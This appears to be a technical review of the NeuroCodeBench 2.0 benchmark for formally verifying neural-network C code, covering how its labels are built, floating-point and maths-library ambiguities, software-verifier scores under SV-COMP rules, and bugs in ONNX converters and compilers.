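A software verifier needs the complete source code of a program. PyTorch and TensorFlow combine several languages, which makes them easy to test but hard to verify, and their results vary between platforms. Manino and colleagues therefore used onnx2c and keras2c, two converters for microcontrollers that turn a network into a standalone C program. The C code specifies details that an ONNX file leaves open, such as the order in which a neuron adds its products. However, the tests represent code for small devices, not the parallel code that runs on GPUs. They also use only 32-bit floating point, so they don't cover quantised networks.

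One test asks whether SoftSign, the activation function from the first section, ever decreases. In simplified form it reads:

```
float softsign(float x) { return x / (1 + fabsf(x)); }

int main() {
    float a = any_float();
    float b = any_float();
    assume(isfinite(a) && isfinite(b) && a <= b);  // precondition
    if (softsign(a) > softsign(b))
        reach_error();                             // forbidden state
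}
```

The function any_float() stands for every 32-bit number, and assume() discards the combinations that don't meet the precondition. The verifier must decide whether any remaining combination reaches the line reach_error(). The label is "unsafe" because the pair of inputs from the first section, 15 and 15.00000286, reaches that line.

The test programs use the format of the annual Competition on Software Verification (SV-COMP), which many verifiers already support. Each program must be contained in a single file and must not rely on behaviour that the C standard leaves undefined. Manino and colleagues merge the property, the network and any libraries into one file, remove compiler-specific instructions, and compile the result as a final check.

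### Running every input

There are about 4.28 billion finite 32-bit numbers. At a hundred million evaluations per second, a computer can run a function on all of them in 43 seconds. The SoftSign test has two inputs, which makes about 9 × 10¹⁸ pairs, but it's enough to go through the numbers in ascending order and compare each result with the previous one. If the results never decrease, the property holds for every pair. With 64-bit numbers, a single pass at the same speed would take more than 5,000 years.

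Manino and colleagues report that they labelled 115 tests of maths and activation functions by running them exhaustively. The tests check properties that textbooks give for the exact functions, such as that cos(x) never exceeds 1 or that log(exp(x)) returns x. In 32-bit arithmetic, 29 of the 115 fail.

Six of these tests involve GLU, an activation function with two independent inputs. Checking all pairs of 32-bit inputs is impossible with academic resources, according to *Accuracy of Mathematical Functions in Single, Double, Double Extended, and Quadruple Precision* (Gladman, Innocente and colleagues, 2025). So the GLU labels must rest on some shortcut, such as the one for SoftSign.

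Exhaustive runs also work for whole networks if they have only one input. Manino and colleagues trained 16 networks to imitate the curve

0.125x⁴ − 0.25x³ − 0.75x² + x + 0.5

for x between −2 and 3. They ran each network on every 32-bit number in this range, about 2.15 billion of them, and found the input with the largest error. The safety property covers an interval 0.1 wide around this input. It requires the network's output to stay within ε of a straight line that approximates the curve there. Since they know the largest deviation from the line, they can choose three values of ε below it, which make the property fail, and three above it, which make it hold. These labels already include the effects of rounding, provided the exhaustive run used the same C code as the test.

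### Turning a formula into a network

For networks with more inputs, the builder can start from a problem whose answer is known and turn it into a network. The SAT tests use a construction similar to the one with which Katz and colleagues argued that verification is NP-complete. Take a formula with two yes/no variables:

(x₁ or x₂) and (not x₁ or x₂) and (not x₁ or not x₂)

With yes as 1 and no as 0, each clause becomes a ReLU neuron that outputs 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true:

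c₁ = max(0, 1 − x₁ − x₂)

c₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

c₃ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

The network's first output is y₁ = 1 − c₁ − c₂ − c₃, which equals 1 exactly when every clause is true. But the inputs can be any numbers from 0 to 1, so the network needs a second output to check that they are really yes or no:

y₂ = x₁ − max(0, 2x₁ − 1) + x₂ − max(0, 2x₂ − 1)

Each variable contributes its distance to the nearer of 0 and 1. The forbidden state is y₁ ≥ 1 and y₂ ≤ 0, so the program is unsafe if the formula has a solution. The last column of the table shows y₁ after adding a fourth clause, (x₁ or not x₂).

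| x₁ | x₂ | y₂ | y₁, three clauses | y₁, four clauses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With three clauses, the program is unsafe because x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1 reach the forbidden state. With four, there is no solution, so the program is safe. Without y₂, the input (0.5, 0.5) would count as a solution in both cases. Copying the check from Katz and colleagues' construction would have produced wrong labels because, as Manino and colleagues point out, it accepts every number between 0 and 1.

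The 96 tests have between 5 and 144 variables and up to six clauses per variable. To make a formula with a solution, Manino and colleagues choose the solution first and generate random clauses that don't contradict it. To make one without a solution, they start from "x₁ and not x₁" and repeatedly replace a clause with two copies, one with "or xₖ" added and the other with "or not xₖ". The four-clause example takes two replacements. Reversing the replacements gives a short proof that the formula has no solution, so these tests are probably much easier than the hardest formulas of the same size.

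The labels remain correct despite rounding. Rounding can let a slightly wrong input pass the check. For example, at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 10⁻¹⁰, a program that adds x₁ and x₂ first rounds away x₂ and computes y₂ = 0. But even in the largest network, y₂ is a sum of 288 terms no larger than 1, and the error bound that holds for any order of addition limits its error to 0.005. Any input that passes the check is therefore very close to a yes/no assignment. If the formula has no solution, that assignment makes some clause false, and y₁ stays far below 1.

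### Other labels by construction

The single-layer tests have two to ten inputs and rely on simple facts about each layer. For example, a linear layer whose weights form the identity matrix must return its input. This also holds in floating-point arithmetic for finite inputs, because multiplying by 1 or 0 and adding zeros never causes rounding.

The known answers for the Hopfield tests are less secure. A Hopfield network repairs a corrupted pattern, in this case a row of ones. In the smallest version, one of the four inputs can take any value from −1 to 1 and the other three equal 1. In the first step, the network applies SoftSign to each input. In each later step, it adds the four results and applies SoftSign to the sum. If the free input is −1, all four outputs are 0.5 after the second step, 0.667 after the third and 0.727 after the fourth. If it is 1, they reach 0.744 after the fourth.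 Over the reals, a larger input never produces a smaller output, so for every other value of the free input, the outputs after the fourth step must lie between 0.727 and 0.744.

Manino and colleagues describe such bounds as provably correct, but the argument assumes that the activation function never decreases, and their own SoftSign test shows that it sometimes does in 32-bit arithmetic. If a property's limit is exactly the value computed at an extreme input, the output for another input might violate that limit in the last digit. Leaving a small gap between the limit and the computed value would rule this out. Testing every possible input would also settle the question for the networks with four inputs, but the largest networks have 64 inputs, and the 31 that are free to vary are too many to test exhaustively.

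### Can a Lipschitz bound label a 32-bit program?

The Lipschitz tests use 18 small networks with two to four inputs, with each input between −1.6 and −1.4. The networks' design guarantees a Lipschitz constant of 1 over the reals. With k inputs, the corners of the region are 0.1√k from its centre, so the output can exceed its value at the centre by at most 0.1√k. Manino and colleagues set three upper limits on each network's output, at one, two and four times this amount above the central value, and label all three properties safe.

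A Lipschitz constant over the reals does not carry over to floating-point execution (discussed in the section on Murray's certificates), so the labels need a margin for rounding. With two inputs, 0.1√k is 0.141, so the doubled limit leaves a margin of at least 0.141 and the quadrupled limit at least 0.424. The networks have only two layers of at most 24 neurons each, and ordinary 32-bit rounding errors in such networks are far smaller than either margin, so these 36 labels are almost certainly right.

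The other 18 safe labels have no guaranteed margin. If a network's output rose as steeply as the design allows all the way to a corner, it would reach the limit exactly, and a single rounding error could push it over. Rounding the stored weights could also raise the Lipschitz constant slightly above 1. The trained networks may well rise less steeply, which would make the labels right, but Manino and colleagues report no check of this on the compiled programs. Raising each limit by an amount proven to cover the rounding errors would guarantee that the labels are right without making the tests much easier.

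For the unsafe labels, they ran each network on 10 million random inputs and recorded the highest output. They set three limits, at a quarter, half and all of the way from the central value to that output. The highest output exceeds the two lower limits, so the input that produced it is a counterexample to both properties. It only equals the third limit, which isn't a violation. Random sampling rarely finds the exact maximum, so some other input almost certainly produces a slightly higher output, but the third label is still a likely guess without a known counterexample.

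### Problems translated from VNN-COMP

The remaining 331 tests come from VNN-COMP 2022 and use six trained networks. Three estimate where a system is likely to move, such as an F-16 that must avoid the ground. The other three control a cart that balances a pole, an aircraft flying in formation and a docking spacecraft. Manino and colleagues convert each ONNX network to C with onnx2c and rewrite the property as a C function with a precondition and a forbidden state.

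The contest's answers are about the reference model, so they may be wrong for the C program. For problems with a known violation, Manino and colleagues ran the contest's counterexamples through the C code. They removed 2 of 208 problems because none of the counterexamples (five for one problem and six for the other) violated the property in the C code. Removing the problems was safer than relabelling them, since another input might still violate the property.

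No such check exists for the 125 safe labels, which make up 28% of all safe labels in the benchmark. Manino and colleagues acknowledge that they had to trust the contest's verifiers, which can be wrong even about the reference model, as Marabou was in 2023. It is encouraging that 99% of the violations recurred in C, but this doesn't mean that 99% of the safe labels are right. A violation needs to recur at only one input, whereas a safe label is wrong if any input breaks the property.

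A software verifier that found a genuine violation in one of these 125 programs would lose points because the program is labeled safe. It would be fairer to run any counterexample that contradicts a safe label and correct the label if the program really fails.

### What the C maths library leaves open

Of the 912 tests, 180 call functions such as exp and tanh from C's standard maths library. Whether such a test is safe can depend on which implementation of the library is used, because the 1999 C standard leaves the accuracy of these functions to each implementation. IEEE 754 requires basic arithmetic and square roots to be correctly rounded, meaning that they return the representable number nearest to the exact result. It only recommends this for functions such as exp, as Gladman and colleagues point out. Manino and colleagues assume correct rounding throughout and warn that some labels may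 be wrong without it.

The property exp(x) ≥ 1 + x shows how this could happen. It holds for real numbers, and also in 32-bit arithmetic with correct rounding, because rounding never reverses the order of two numbers. But when x is between 0 and 0.0004, the two sides differ by less than the gap between neighbouring 32-bit numbers. If a library returns the 32-bit number just below the correctly rounded result, exp(x) can be less than 1 + x, which makes the program unsafe.

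Gladman and colleagues ran 13 libraries on every 32-bit input to measure how large such errors get. The table gives the largest error in units of the gap between neighbouring floating-point numbers. A correctly rounded result is never off by more than 0.5 of these units.

| Library | exp | tanh | erf |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLVM libc | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| GNU libc | 0.502 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Apple | 0.514 | 0.817 | 0.501 |
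| musl | 0.502 | 2.19 | 0.968 |
| Microsoft | 0.501 | 1.27 | 3.99 |
| CUDA (Nvidia GPUs) | 1.94 | 1.82 | 1.04 |

Developers may not notice errors of this size. The GNU C Library's tests flag only errors above 9 units in most formats, according to the *Errors in Math Functions* page of its manual. Results can also differ between processors because some libraries use different code for different chips.

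One remedy is to include the source code of the maths functions in the test, so that the verifier can use their actual code instead of assumptions about what they do. Manino and colleagues supply two sets of functions for this purpose, one of them from musl, a compact C library. musl's *Mathematical Library* guarantees correct rounding for square roots and sets a target of errors below 1.5 units for most other functions. The measured error for tanh exceeds this target, although the documentation doesn't list tanh among the notable exceptions.

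The other set comes from CORE-MATH, whose functions are correctly rounded, which matches the assumption behind the labels. *The CORE-MATH Project* reports that its 32-bit functions are about as fast as those of GNU libc and in some cases up to three times faster. Manino and colleagues left out the CORE-MATH sine and cosine because they use 128-bit arithmetic, which most software verifiers don't support.

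Adding musl's code removes the ambiguity but may change the right answer. A label that is correct for a correctly rounded tanh could be wrong for musl's version, and Manino and colleagues don't describe separate labels for the programs with musl. The benchmark's developers should rerun the exhaustive tests with each library and publish separate labels for each.

Correctly rounded functions are becoming easier to get. GNU libc has adopted code from CORE-MATH, and *Accuracy of Mathematical Functions* (Gladman, Innocente and colleagues, 2026) reports that GNU libc and LLVM libc have since added more correctly rounded functions. Intel's library now lets programmers choose between the ordinary log and a correctly rounded cr_log. A developer can therefore often pick a library that satisfies the benchmark's assumption, at least on a CPU.

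Even basic arithmetic in C can depend on the compiler and processor. On older 32-bit Intel processors, GCC by default computes with extra precision and rounds again when it stores the result. In an example from the musl documentation, adding 2⁵² to 0.5 + 2⁻⁵⁰ in 64-bit floating point gives 2⁵² + 1 on most machines but 2⁵² on these. A C program specifies much more of the deployment environment than an ONNX file does, but a label still has to state which arithmetic it assumes.

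### Mistakes in version 1.0

The first version of the benchmark, from 2023, had 607 tests in six categories. It had no SAT or Lipschitz tests, and softmax was the only layer it tested by itself. Manino and colleagues derived its labels for maths and activation functions from the functions' mathematical structure. Version 2.0 lists exhaustive runs as the source of these labels. This is safer because a property that holds for the exact function can fail after rounding.

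SV-COMP adopted version 1.0 for its 2024 contest, and the preparations exposed mistakes in the tests. Manino and colleagues list ten programs that needed corrections, including one they found themselves. In two lunar lander tests, a number had lost its exponent, so no input met the precondition. A property that covers no inputs holds automatically, so the label "unsafe" on one of these tests was wrong. Two other tests had a reversed inequality. In one Hopfield test, the output approached 1 but did not quite reach it for every input, so the label "safe" was wrong. Only ten of the 607 tests are on the list, but these errors show why outsiders need to be able to inspect and run the tests.

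### Small enough to label, large enough to matter

The most reliable labels come from running a program on every possible input, but the programs small enough for this are the least realistic. Exhaustive runs are practical for one 32-bit input, but a Lipschitz test with two inputs has 2.8 trillion possible pairs, and one with four inputs has about 8 × 10²⁴ combinations. Engineers also have the least need for a verifier on tests that can be labeled exhaustively. For example, an interval 0.1 wide around x = 2.5 contains only about 420,000 32-bit numbers, and running a small network on all of them takes little time. Such tests are still useful for catching tools that give wrong answers, because a tool that fails on them can't be trusted on programs too large to check this way.

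Constructed networks can be larger, but they look less like trained ones. The largest network in the benchmark encodes a formula with 144 variables and 864 clauses and has 169,346 parameters, all small whole numbers, unlike the weights that training produces. The largest trained networks, from the reinforcement learning category, have about 70,000 parameters, and their safe labels are the ones that nobody has checked in C. Network verifiers can handle more than a million neurons for some robustness properties, but software verifiers struggle even with the benchmark's smaller networks. Manino and colleagues therefore included many tiny programs, so that even a modest improvement in a tool raises its score.

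Unsafe labels don't have this problem, because anyone can confirm a counterexample by running the program once, however large the network is. Trustworthy safe labels for larger networks would need proofs that account for rounding. Murray's certificates could provide these proofs, since they work for digit classifiers with 784 inputs. But the certifier's code is unverified, so a benchmark builder should confirm the labels with a second, independently written tool.

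## How software verifiers score on neural network code

Manino and colleagues tested eight software verifiers on NeuroCodeBench 2.0. They ran the versions that competed in SV-COMP 2024, unchanged, and allowed each tool 900 seconds of processor time, four cores and 15 GB of memory per program. On average, a tool gave the right answer for 11% of the 912 programs, a wrong answer for 3% and no answer for the rest.

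### From code to a formula

CBMC and ESBMC, the two tools with the most correct answers, use bounded model checking, which turns a program into a logical formula. Take a neuron with two inputs whose output must be at least 1.4:

```
float s = 0.15f;
for (int i = 0; i < 2; i++)
    s = s + w[i] * x[i];
if (s < 0) s = 0;
if (s < 1.4f) reach_error();
```

The tool unrolls the loop, which means that it writes out the loop's body once for each repetition. It also gives s a new name every time its value changes:

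s₀ = 0.15

s₁ = s₀ ⊕ (w₀ ⊗ x₀)

s₂ = s₁ ⊕ (w₁ ⊗ x₁)

s₃ = 0 if s₂ < 0, otherwise s₂

The circled symbols stand for 32-bit addition and multiplication, including the rounding. The tool adds the precondition on the inputs and the forbidden outcome, s₃ < 1.4, to the formula and passes it to an SMT solver, which looks for a counterexample.

The method is "bounded" because the tool unrolls each loop only a limited number of times, which leaves longer runs of many programs unchecked. This matters less for neural networks because the loops in a typical network's code repeat a fixed number of times, so the tool can unroll them completely and cover every run.

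The formulas get very large, though. A 32-bit floating-point number has 24 significant binary digits, so multiplying two such numbers takes up to 24 × 24 = 576 one-bit products. A network with 70,000 weights, about the size of the largest trained networks in the benchmark, therefore needs up to about 40 million one-bit products before the solver simplifies anything.

### Right and wrong verdicts

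| Verifier | Correct "safe" | Correct "unsafe" | Wrong "safe" | Wrong "unsafe" | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBMC | 66 | 305 | 0 | 121 | 420 |
| ESBMC | 76 | 86 | 0 | 0 | 750 |
| Pinaka | 44 | 71 | 0 | 82 | 715 |
| PeSCo | 24 | 25 | 10 | 0 | 853 |
| CPAchecker | 18 | 19 | 0 | 0 | 875 |
| UAutomizer | 9 | 27 | 0 | 12 | 864 |
| 2LS | 12 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 898 |
| DIVINE | 6 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 903 |

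(The paper's text gives CBMC 440 inconclusive results, but the entries in its own table add up to 420.)

CBMC produced nearly half of all correct verdicts and more than half of the wrong ones. All its errors were false alarms, which waste an engineer's time but are easy to identify if the tool reports a counterexample.

PeSCo's errors are more serious. Ten of its 34 "safe" verdicts were wrong, all for programs that encode SAT formulas with a planted solution.

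Most of CBMC's false alarms seem to come from the C maths library. CBMC has no exact description of functions such as exp, so it usually lets them return any number, or any number in a plausible range. A "safe" verdict is still valid, because the true value is among those that CBMC considers. But CBMC can also report violations that the real function never causes. For example, a tool that lets cos return anything from −1 to 1 would report that cos(x) and cos(−x) can differ.

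Calls to the maths library can't explain all 121 false alarms, because 24 of them were for SAT programs, which make no such calls. When Manino and colleagues ran CBMC's counterexamples for these programs, the outputs did not violate the property.

The same weakness can make a verdict correct by luck. A tool that reports "unsafe" for almost any program that calls exp will be right whenever the program is unsafe. Manino and colleagues compared each verdict with the label but did not require a working counterexample, and they acknowledge that some correct verdicts may be lucky guesses. CBMC's 305 correct "unsafe" verdicts may overstate what it can do.

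Some answers are missing for reasons other than the difficulty of the problem. More than half of the runs without an answer ended close to the time limit, but almost a third ended within the first few seconds, often because the tool didn't support a function in the program. 2LS, for instance, checks the program for any of a list of maths functions and stops if it finds one.

### How large a network can they handle?

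The table shows the share of programs in each category that received a correct verdict.

| Category | Average of eight tools | CBMC | ESBMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single layers | 42% | 80% | 84% |
| Activation functions | 25% | 40% | 47% |
| Maths functions | 16% | 38% | 43% |
| Lipschitz-bounded networks | 10% | 51% | 15% |
| SAT formulas | 8% | 43% | 17% |
| Polynomial approximation | 7% | 47% | 6% |
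| Hopfield networks | 6% | 45% | 0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 3% | 27% | 0% |
| Probability density | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The last two categories contain trained networks from VNN-COMP, which have only 64 to 512 neurons. The 3% for reinforcement learning is an average across eight tools. CBMC scored 27%, and the other seven scored zero.

Besides size, calls to the maths library probably make code harder to verify. The tools did better on whole layers than on single maths functions, and only 44% of the layer tests call the library, compared with 77% of the activation tests and all the maths tests.

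Manino and colleagues looked more closely at ESBMC because it gave the most correct verdicts of the tools that made no mistakes. It solved 16 of the 108 Lipschitz tests. Ten of these used the smallest networks, which have four neurons per layer and about 70 parameters. The other six used larger networks and were all unsafe, so ESBMC needed to find only one counterexample for each. Among the SAT tests, it solved all those with five variables and four of those with eight. These networks have at most about 700 parameters.

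ESBMC's memory use rises with the size of the SAT networks at first, but drops to almost nothing above about 6,000 parameters. Manino and colleagues think that ESBMC runs out of time on these larger networks while it is still turning the code into a formula, before it starts the solver, which needs far more memory.

In the polynomial category, ESBMC solved the six simplest of 96 tests. These networks have a single 32-bit input, and running them on every possible input, which is how the tests were labelled, is still the better way to verify them.

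Network verifiers scale to much larger networks than general-purpose software verifiers, partly because they use bounds on each neuron to avoid most case splits, while software verifiers treat the network like any other code. Manino and colleagues plan to adapt these methods to floating-point code. *QNNVerifier*, described in the section on quantised networks, already does something similar by giving ESBMC bounds for each neuron, so the scores of unmodified tools may understate what software verification can achieve.

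### Supplying the maths library

Missing maths functions seem to cause many of the errors, so Manino and colleagues repeated the experiment with the functions' source code included in each program. They used code from musl and from CORE-MATH. Each table cell gives the number of correct verdicts, then the number of wrong ones.

| Verifier | No library code | musl | CORE-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBMC | 371 / 121 | 354 / 25 | 375 / 69 |
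| ESBMC | 162 / 0 | 147 / 3 | 131 / 0 |
| Pinaka | 115 / 82 | 123 / 5 | 112 / 24 |
| PeSCo | 49 / 10 | 46 / 45 | 48 / 10 |
| CPAchecker | 37 / 0 | 46 / 17 | 39 / 0 |

For CBMC and Pinaka, musl removed most of the false alarms and barely changed the number of correct verdicts. CBMC's 25 remaining errors probably include the 24 on SAT programs.

PeSCo and CPAchecker, which share much of their code, gave more verdicts but did not become more reliable. PeSCo's wrong "safe" verdicts rose from 10 to 27, and it also began to raise false alarms. Some of these verdicts might be right and the labels wrong, since the labels assume correct rounding, which musl doesn't always provide. Wrong labels don't explain ESBMC's three new false alarms, because Manino and colleagues ran the counterexamples and none violated the property.

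ESBMC solved fewer programs with either library, probably because it had more code to analyse. DIVINE and UAutomizer began returning "unknown" for all 912 programs, including those that never call a maths function.

### The scoring rules decide the ranking

CBMC has the most correct verdicts and would rank first if only those counted, but SV-COMP also deducts points for wrong ones. According to SV-COMP's *Call for Participation*, a correct "safe" verdict earns 2 points and a correct "unsafe" verdict earns 1, because finding an error should be easier than proving there is none. A false alarm loses 16 points and a wrong "safe" verdict loses 32. Giving no verdict scores zero. The penalties are large so that a single right answer can't make up for a wrong one and a tool that answers at random ends up with a negative score.

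The next table applies these points to the results without library code. It is only an illustration, because it leaves out SV-COMP's checks on the evidence for each verdict. The last column counts only "safe" verdicts. SV-COMP introduced this rule in 2026 for a separate ranking of tools by how well they prove programs correct (Beyer and Strejček, 2026, *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB*).

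| Verifier | Correct verdicts | SV-COMP points | Points for "safe" verdicts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESBMC | 162 | 238 | 152 |
| CPAchecker | 37 | 55 | 36 |
| 2LS | 14 | 26 | 24 |
| DIVINE | 9 | 15 | 12 |
| UAutomizer | 36 | −147 | 18 |
| PeSCo | 49 | −247 | −272 |
| Pinaka | 115 | −1,153 | 88 |
| CBMC | 371 | −1,499 | 132 |

When false alarms are penalized, CBMC falls from first place to last, behind a tool that answered 14 questions. It also scores lower than a program that always answers "unknown" would. ESBMC overtakes CBMC at any penalty above about 1.6 points per false alarm.

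Whether CBMC deserves last place depends on how the results will be used. An engineer deciding whether a network is safe to deploy should care most about the "safe" verdicts, and all 66 of CBMC's were correct. By that measure, CBMC comes second and PeSCo, the only tool that called unsafe programs safe, comes last. Yet the overall score puts PeSCo well above CBMC. A benchmark for safety-critical networks should therefore report false "safe" and false "unsafe" verdicts separately, whether or not it also gives an overall score.

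SV-COMP also requires a tool to support its verdict with a "witness", such as a description of the run that reaches the error. At least one independent checking tool has to confirm the witness within a time limit (90 seconds for a violation), or even a correct verdict scores no points. In the category for floating-point programs, however, only "unsafe" verdicts need a witness. A tool can give a "safe" verdict, which matters most for a neural network, without any evidence, because the witness formats and checkers can't yet handle proofs of safety in that category.

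Checking the witnesses would not change which tool leads the table. It could only remove points for correct "unsafe" verdicts, which would leave ESBMC with at least 152 points and push CBMC further down. Manino and colleagues left the checks out because the checkers are also software verifiers and can make the same mistakes. A simpler test for "unsafe" verdicts is to compile the program and run it on the reported inputs, much as VNN-COMP does. Only CBMC and ESBMC, of the eight tools, reported a complete counterexample, so a benchmark using this test would have to require one from every tool.

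### Do the tools improve, or only their scores?

SV-COMP publishes its test programs in advance. During a training phase, the organisers run every tool on them and publish the results, so teams can repair and resubmit their tools. When version 1.0 of NeuroCodeBench entered the 2024 contest, its authors saw far fewer wrong verdicts than in their own 2023 tests. Developers of other tools told them informally that they had fixed many of the errors because of the benchmark.

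The most detailed evidence is about ESBMC. Manino and colleagues ran nine yearly versions of it on NeuroCodeBench 2.0. The points are again illustrative.

| ESBMC version | Correct | Wrong "safe" | Wrong "unsafe" | SV-COMP points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 110 | 10 | 73 | −1,295 |
| 2021 | 211 | 34 | 81 | −2,054 |
| 2022 | 421 | 234 | 81 | −8,013 |
| 2023 | 436 | 210 | 85 | −7,299 |
| 2024 | 162 | 0 | 0 | 238 |
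| 2025 | 231 | 10 | 0 | 45 |
| 2026 | 114 | 0 | 0 | 173 |

Between 2023 and 2024, after the release of version 1.0, ESBMC's wrong verdicts fell from 295 to zero. Many of them had come from a bug, unnoticed since about 2022, in its k-induction, a technique for extending a proof from a few repetitions of a loop to any number of them. Correct verdicts also fell, from 436 to 162, but ESBMC probably lost little ability, because the 2023 version answered "safe" for 555 of the 912 programs and was bound to be right about many of them.

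The repair seems to have done more than fit the published tests. The 2024 version predates the release of the 305 tests that are new in version 2.0, and it made no mistakes on them either. At least 90 of its 162 correct verdicts were for these new programs. The evidence isn't fully independent, though, because everyone who wrote the paper also works on ESBMC. They say they made no changes to the tool for the study, but a team that builds a benchmark and a verifier side by side will naturally find its own verifier's bugs first.

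CBMC shows that publishing a benchmark doesn't improve a tool unless someone repairs it. At least 61 of CBMC's 121 false alarms were for programs carried over from version 1.0 of the benchmark, which its developers could have examined before the 2024 contest. In 2026, SV-COMP listed CBMC, Pinaka, PeSCo, 2LS and DIVINE as inactive, meaning that it ran these old tools without a team to support them.

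Of the three latest versions of ESBMC, the 2025 version solved the most programs but would score the lowest because it produced ten false certificates. The 2026 version made no mistakes but solved only 114 programs and ran out of time on the other 798. Manino and colleagues don't explain the drop. It is hard to reconcile with the worry that developers are tuning ESBMC to the benchmark, since a tuned tool should have done better after version 2.0 of the benchmark came out.

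In SV-COMP's official 2026 results, the neural network programs are one of eight sets in the floating-point category (*Benchmark Verification Tasks*, 2026). ESBMC scored highest in this category, with 1,009 of a possible 2,371 points, while PeSCo got 547, Pinaka −351 and CBMC −785 (SV-COMP, 2026). These scores roughly agree with the illustration above, and the contest's organisers ran the tools themselves. But the scores don't show how much the neural network programs contributed. The whole category contains 429 unsafe programs, fewer than the 462 in NeuroCodeBench 2.0, so the contest must have left out or relabelled some of NeuroCodeBench's unsafe programs.

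SV-COMP's rules limit how developers can tune their tools to the benchmark. A tool may not recognise a program by its name, comments or variable names, and the organisers may rename variables to prevent this. But a tool may change its behaviour when a program calls a standard library function, so a developer could eliminate many wrong verdicts by returning "unknown" whenever a program calls tanh. This would make the tool more trustworthy but no better at reasoning about tanh. Readers can't distinguish this from a real repair by the score alone, but the number of correct verdicts on programs that call the library would help.

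A more direct test would generate new programs after the teams have submitted their tools. The SAT tests suit this because their builder can produce any number of new formulas with known answers. SV-COMP avoids unseen programs on the grounds that C leaves some details open and participants need to agree beforehand on what each program means. This objection is reasonable for programs that call exp or tanh, but a SAT network uses only basic arithmetic and comparisons, and its makers could state the rounding rules in advance.

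## Errors introduced by file formats, converters and compilers

A software verifier checks code that a converter has already produced. Network verifiers check the ONNX file before conversion, so their proofs hold for the running program only if the converter or compiler interprets the file as the verifier did. The interpretations can differ because ONNX allows more than one, and because converters and compilers have bugs.

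### What an ONNX file leaves undefined

ONNX's documentation describes what each operator, or type of operation, does. One of the most common is convolution, which slides a small set of weights (the filter) across an image, multiplies the numbers that overlap and adds up the products. ONNX's *Conv*, the reference page for this operator, gives exact rules for the sizes of the input and output. But its one-sentence description of the calculation is that the operator takes an input and a filter "and computes the output". Cordeiro and colleagues criticised this wording, which remains in version 22. They also noted that the pages for some other operators refer to NumPy, PyTorch or TensorFlow for details.

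The worked examples on the page don't show whether to reverse the filter before multiplying, or in what order to add the products. In mathematics, a convolution reverses the filter, but machine-learning libraries usually don't. For a filter of 1, 2, 3 and inputs of 4, 5, 6, the result is 28 with reversal and 32 without it. Every example uses a filter of ones, which is the same in both directions. The examples also contain only small whole numbers, whose sum is exact in any order.

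The page also does not specify the precision of the running total, so two chips can comply with the documentation and return different results. Suppose a convolution with 16-bit inputs and outputs has to add 2,048, 1 and 1. A chip that keeps the total in 16-bit IEEE format loses each 1 to rounding and returns 2,048. A chip that keeps it in 32 bits and rounds at the end returns 2,050.

ONNX deliberately allows some of this freedom by defining certain operators as functions made of simpler operators. According to the format's general specification, a runtime that has no dedicated code for such a function may run the simpler operators instead, and these can round differently than dedicated code would.

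Tools can also get a setting wrong when its meaning is clear. In *X-CUBE-AI 10.2.1 / ST Edge AI Core 2.2.0*, a post on the chipmaker STMicroelectronics' forum, DatTran (2026) reports that one of the company's importers ignores a convolution's dilation. This setting spaces out the filter's weights. In the example, the output should have 80 positions, but by the formula in the post the importer produces 86. The report comes from one user and had no replies. A wrong output length is easier to notice than a misread setting that changes only the output's values.

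A working group called SONNX is writing a stricter profile of ONNX for safety-related systems. Jenn presented its goals and first results in *SONNX*, a talk at a 2026 conference. The group has written documents for operators such as addition, convolution and matrix multiplication. Each document describes the operator in words, in mathematics and by example, and states which inputs and settings the profile allows. The group then derives formal definitions in Why3, a platform for machine-checked proofs. Critical Software's *Dependable AI* announces two 2026 papers from one of the group's member companies on giving operators and whole networks a precise meaning.

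### What to compare an implementation with

If the ONNX file is ambiguous, a benchmark builder needs another reference. The original PyTorch program gives a definite answer for any input, but its rounding depends on the machine, and the verifier proved nothing about it. A second ONNX runtime is easy to run, but two runtimes can share a mistake. A mathematical definition of each operator, like those from SONNX, is closest to what the verifier proved. It specifies, for instance, whether a convolution reverses its filter, but not how a chip should round the sum, so the benchmark still needs a deviation bound or a direct check of the safety property.

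The verifier may also have misread the file. An easy precaution is to evaluate the verifier's own version of the network on a few inputs and compare the results with the runtime's. This would normally reveal a reversed filter at once.

The draft aviation guidance ED-324/ARP6983 distinguishes exact from approximate replication of a trained model. Verifying either kind requires a model file with only one possible meaning, because a program must be compared with that meaning to confirm an exact match or to measure the error in an approximation.

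### Running a model two ways

Researchers look for faults in converters and compilers mainly by differential testing, in which they generate a model, run it in two ways that should agree, and compare the outputs. NNSmith (Liu et al., 2023), an influential early example, builds a random network one operator at a time, ensuring that the data shapes fit together. It then searches for inputs that don't lead to infinities or undefined results, because these would make the comparison meaningless. Finally, it runs the network with and without compilation, which tests the compiler rather than any particular deployed network.

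The method also works on tools that only rewrite files, such as the ONNX Optimizer, which simplifies a network before it runs. In *DiTOX*, Louloudakis and Rajan tested the optimizer and found 15 issues, 14 of them new, including crashes and losses of accuracy. The issues affected 9 of the optimizer's 47 kinds of rewriting, as well as the optimizer in general.

A compiler bug that produces wrong outputs without warning is more dangerous than one that causes a crash. *Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined a year of high-priority bug reports for PyTorch. Of the 138 reports about its compiler, 57 (41%) were about silent wrong outputs, almost as many as were about crashes.

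Li and colleagues then collected 116 silent bugs that PyTorch's developers had confirmed, and built a benchmark from the 77 that they could reproduce on ordinary hardware and match to a repair. The benchmark grades testing tools against the developers' repairs. A tool gets credit for a bug if one of its tests fails on the PyTorch version just before the repair and passes on the version just after. Five tools, including NNSmith, together found 26 of the 77 bugs.

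| Where the fault was | Bugs in the benchmark | Found by at least one tool |
|---|---|---|
| Recording the program's operations | 15 | 0 |
| Translating individual operators | 33 | 17 |
| Managing memory | 22 | 6 |
| Elsewhere | 7 | 3 |

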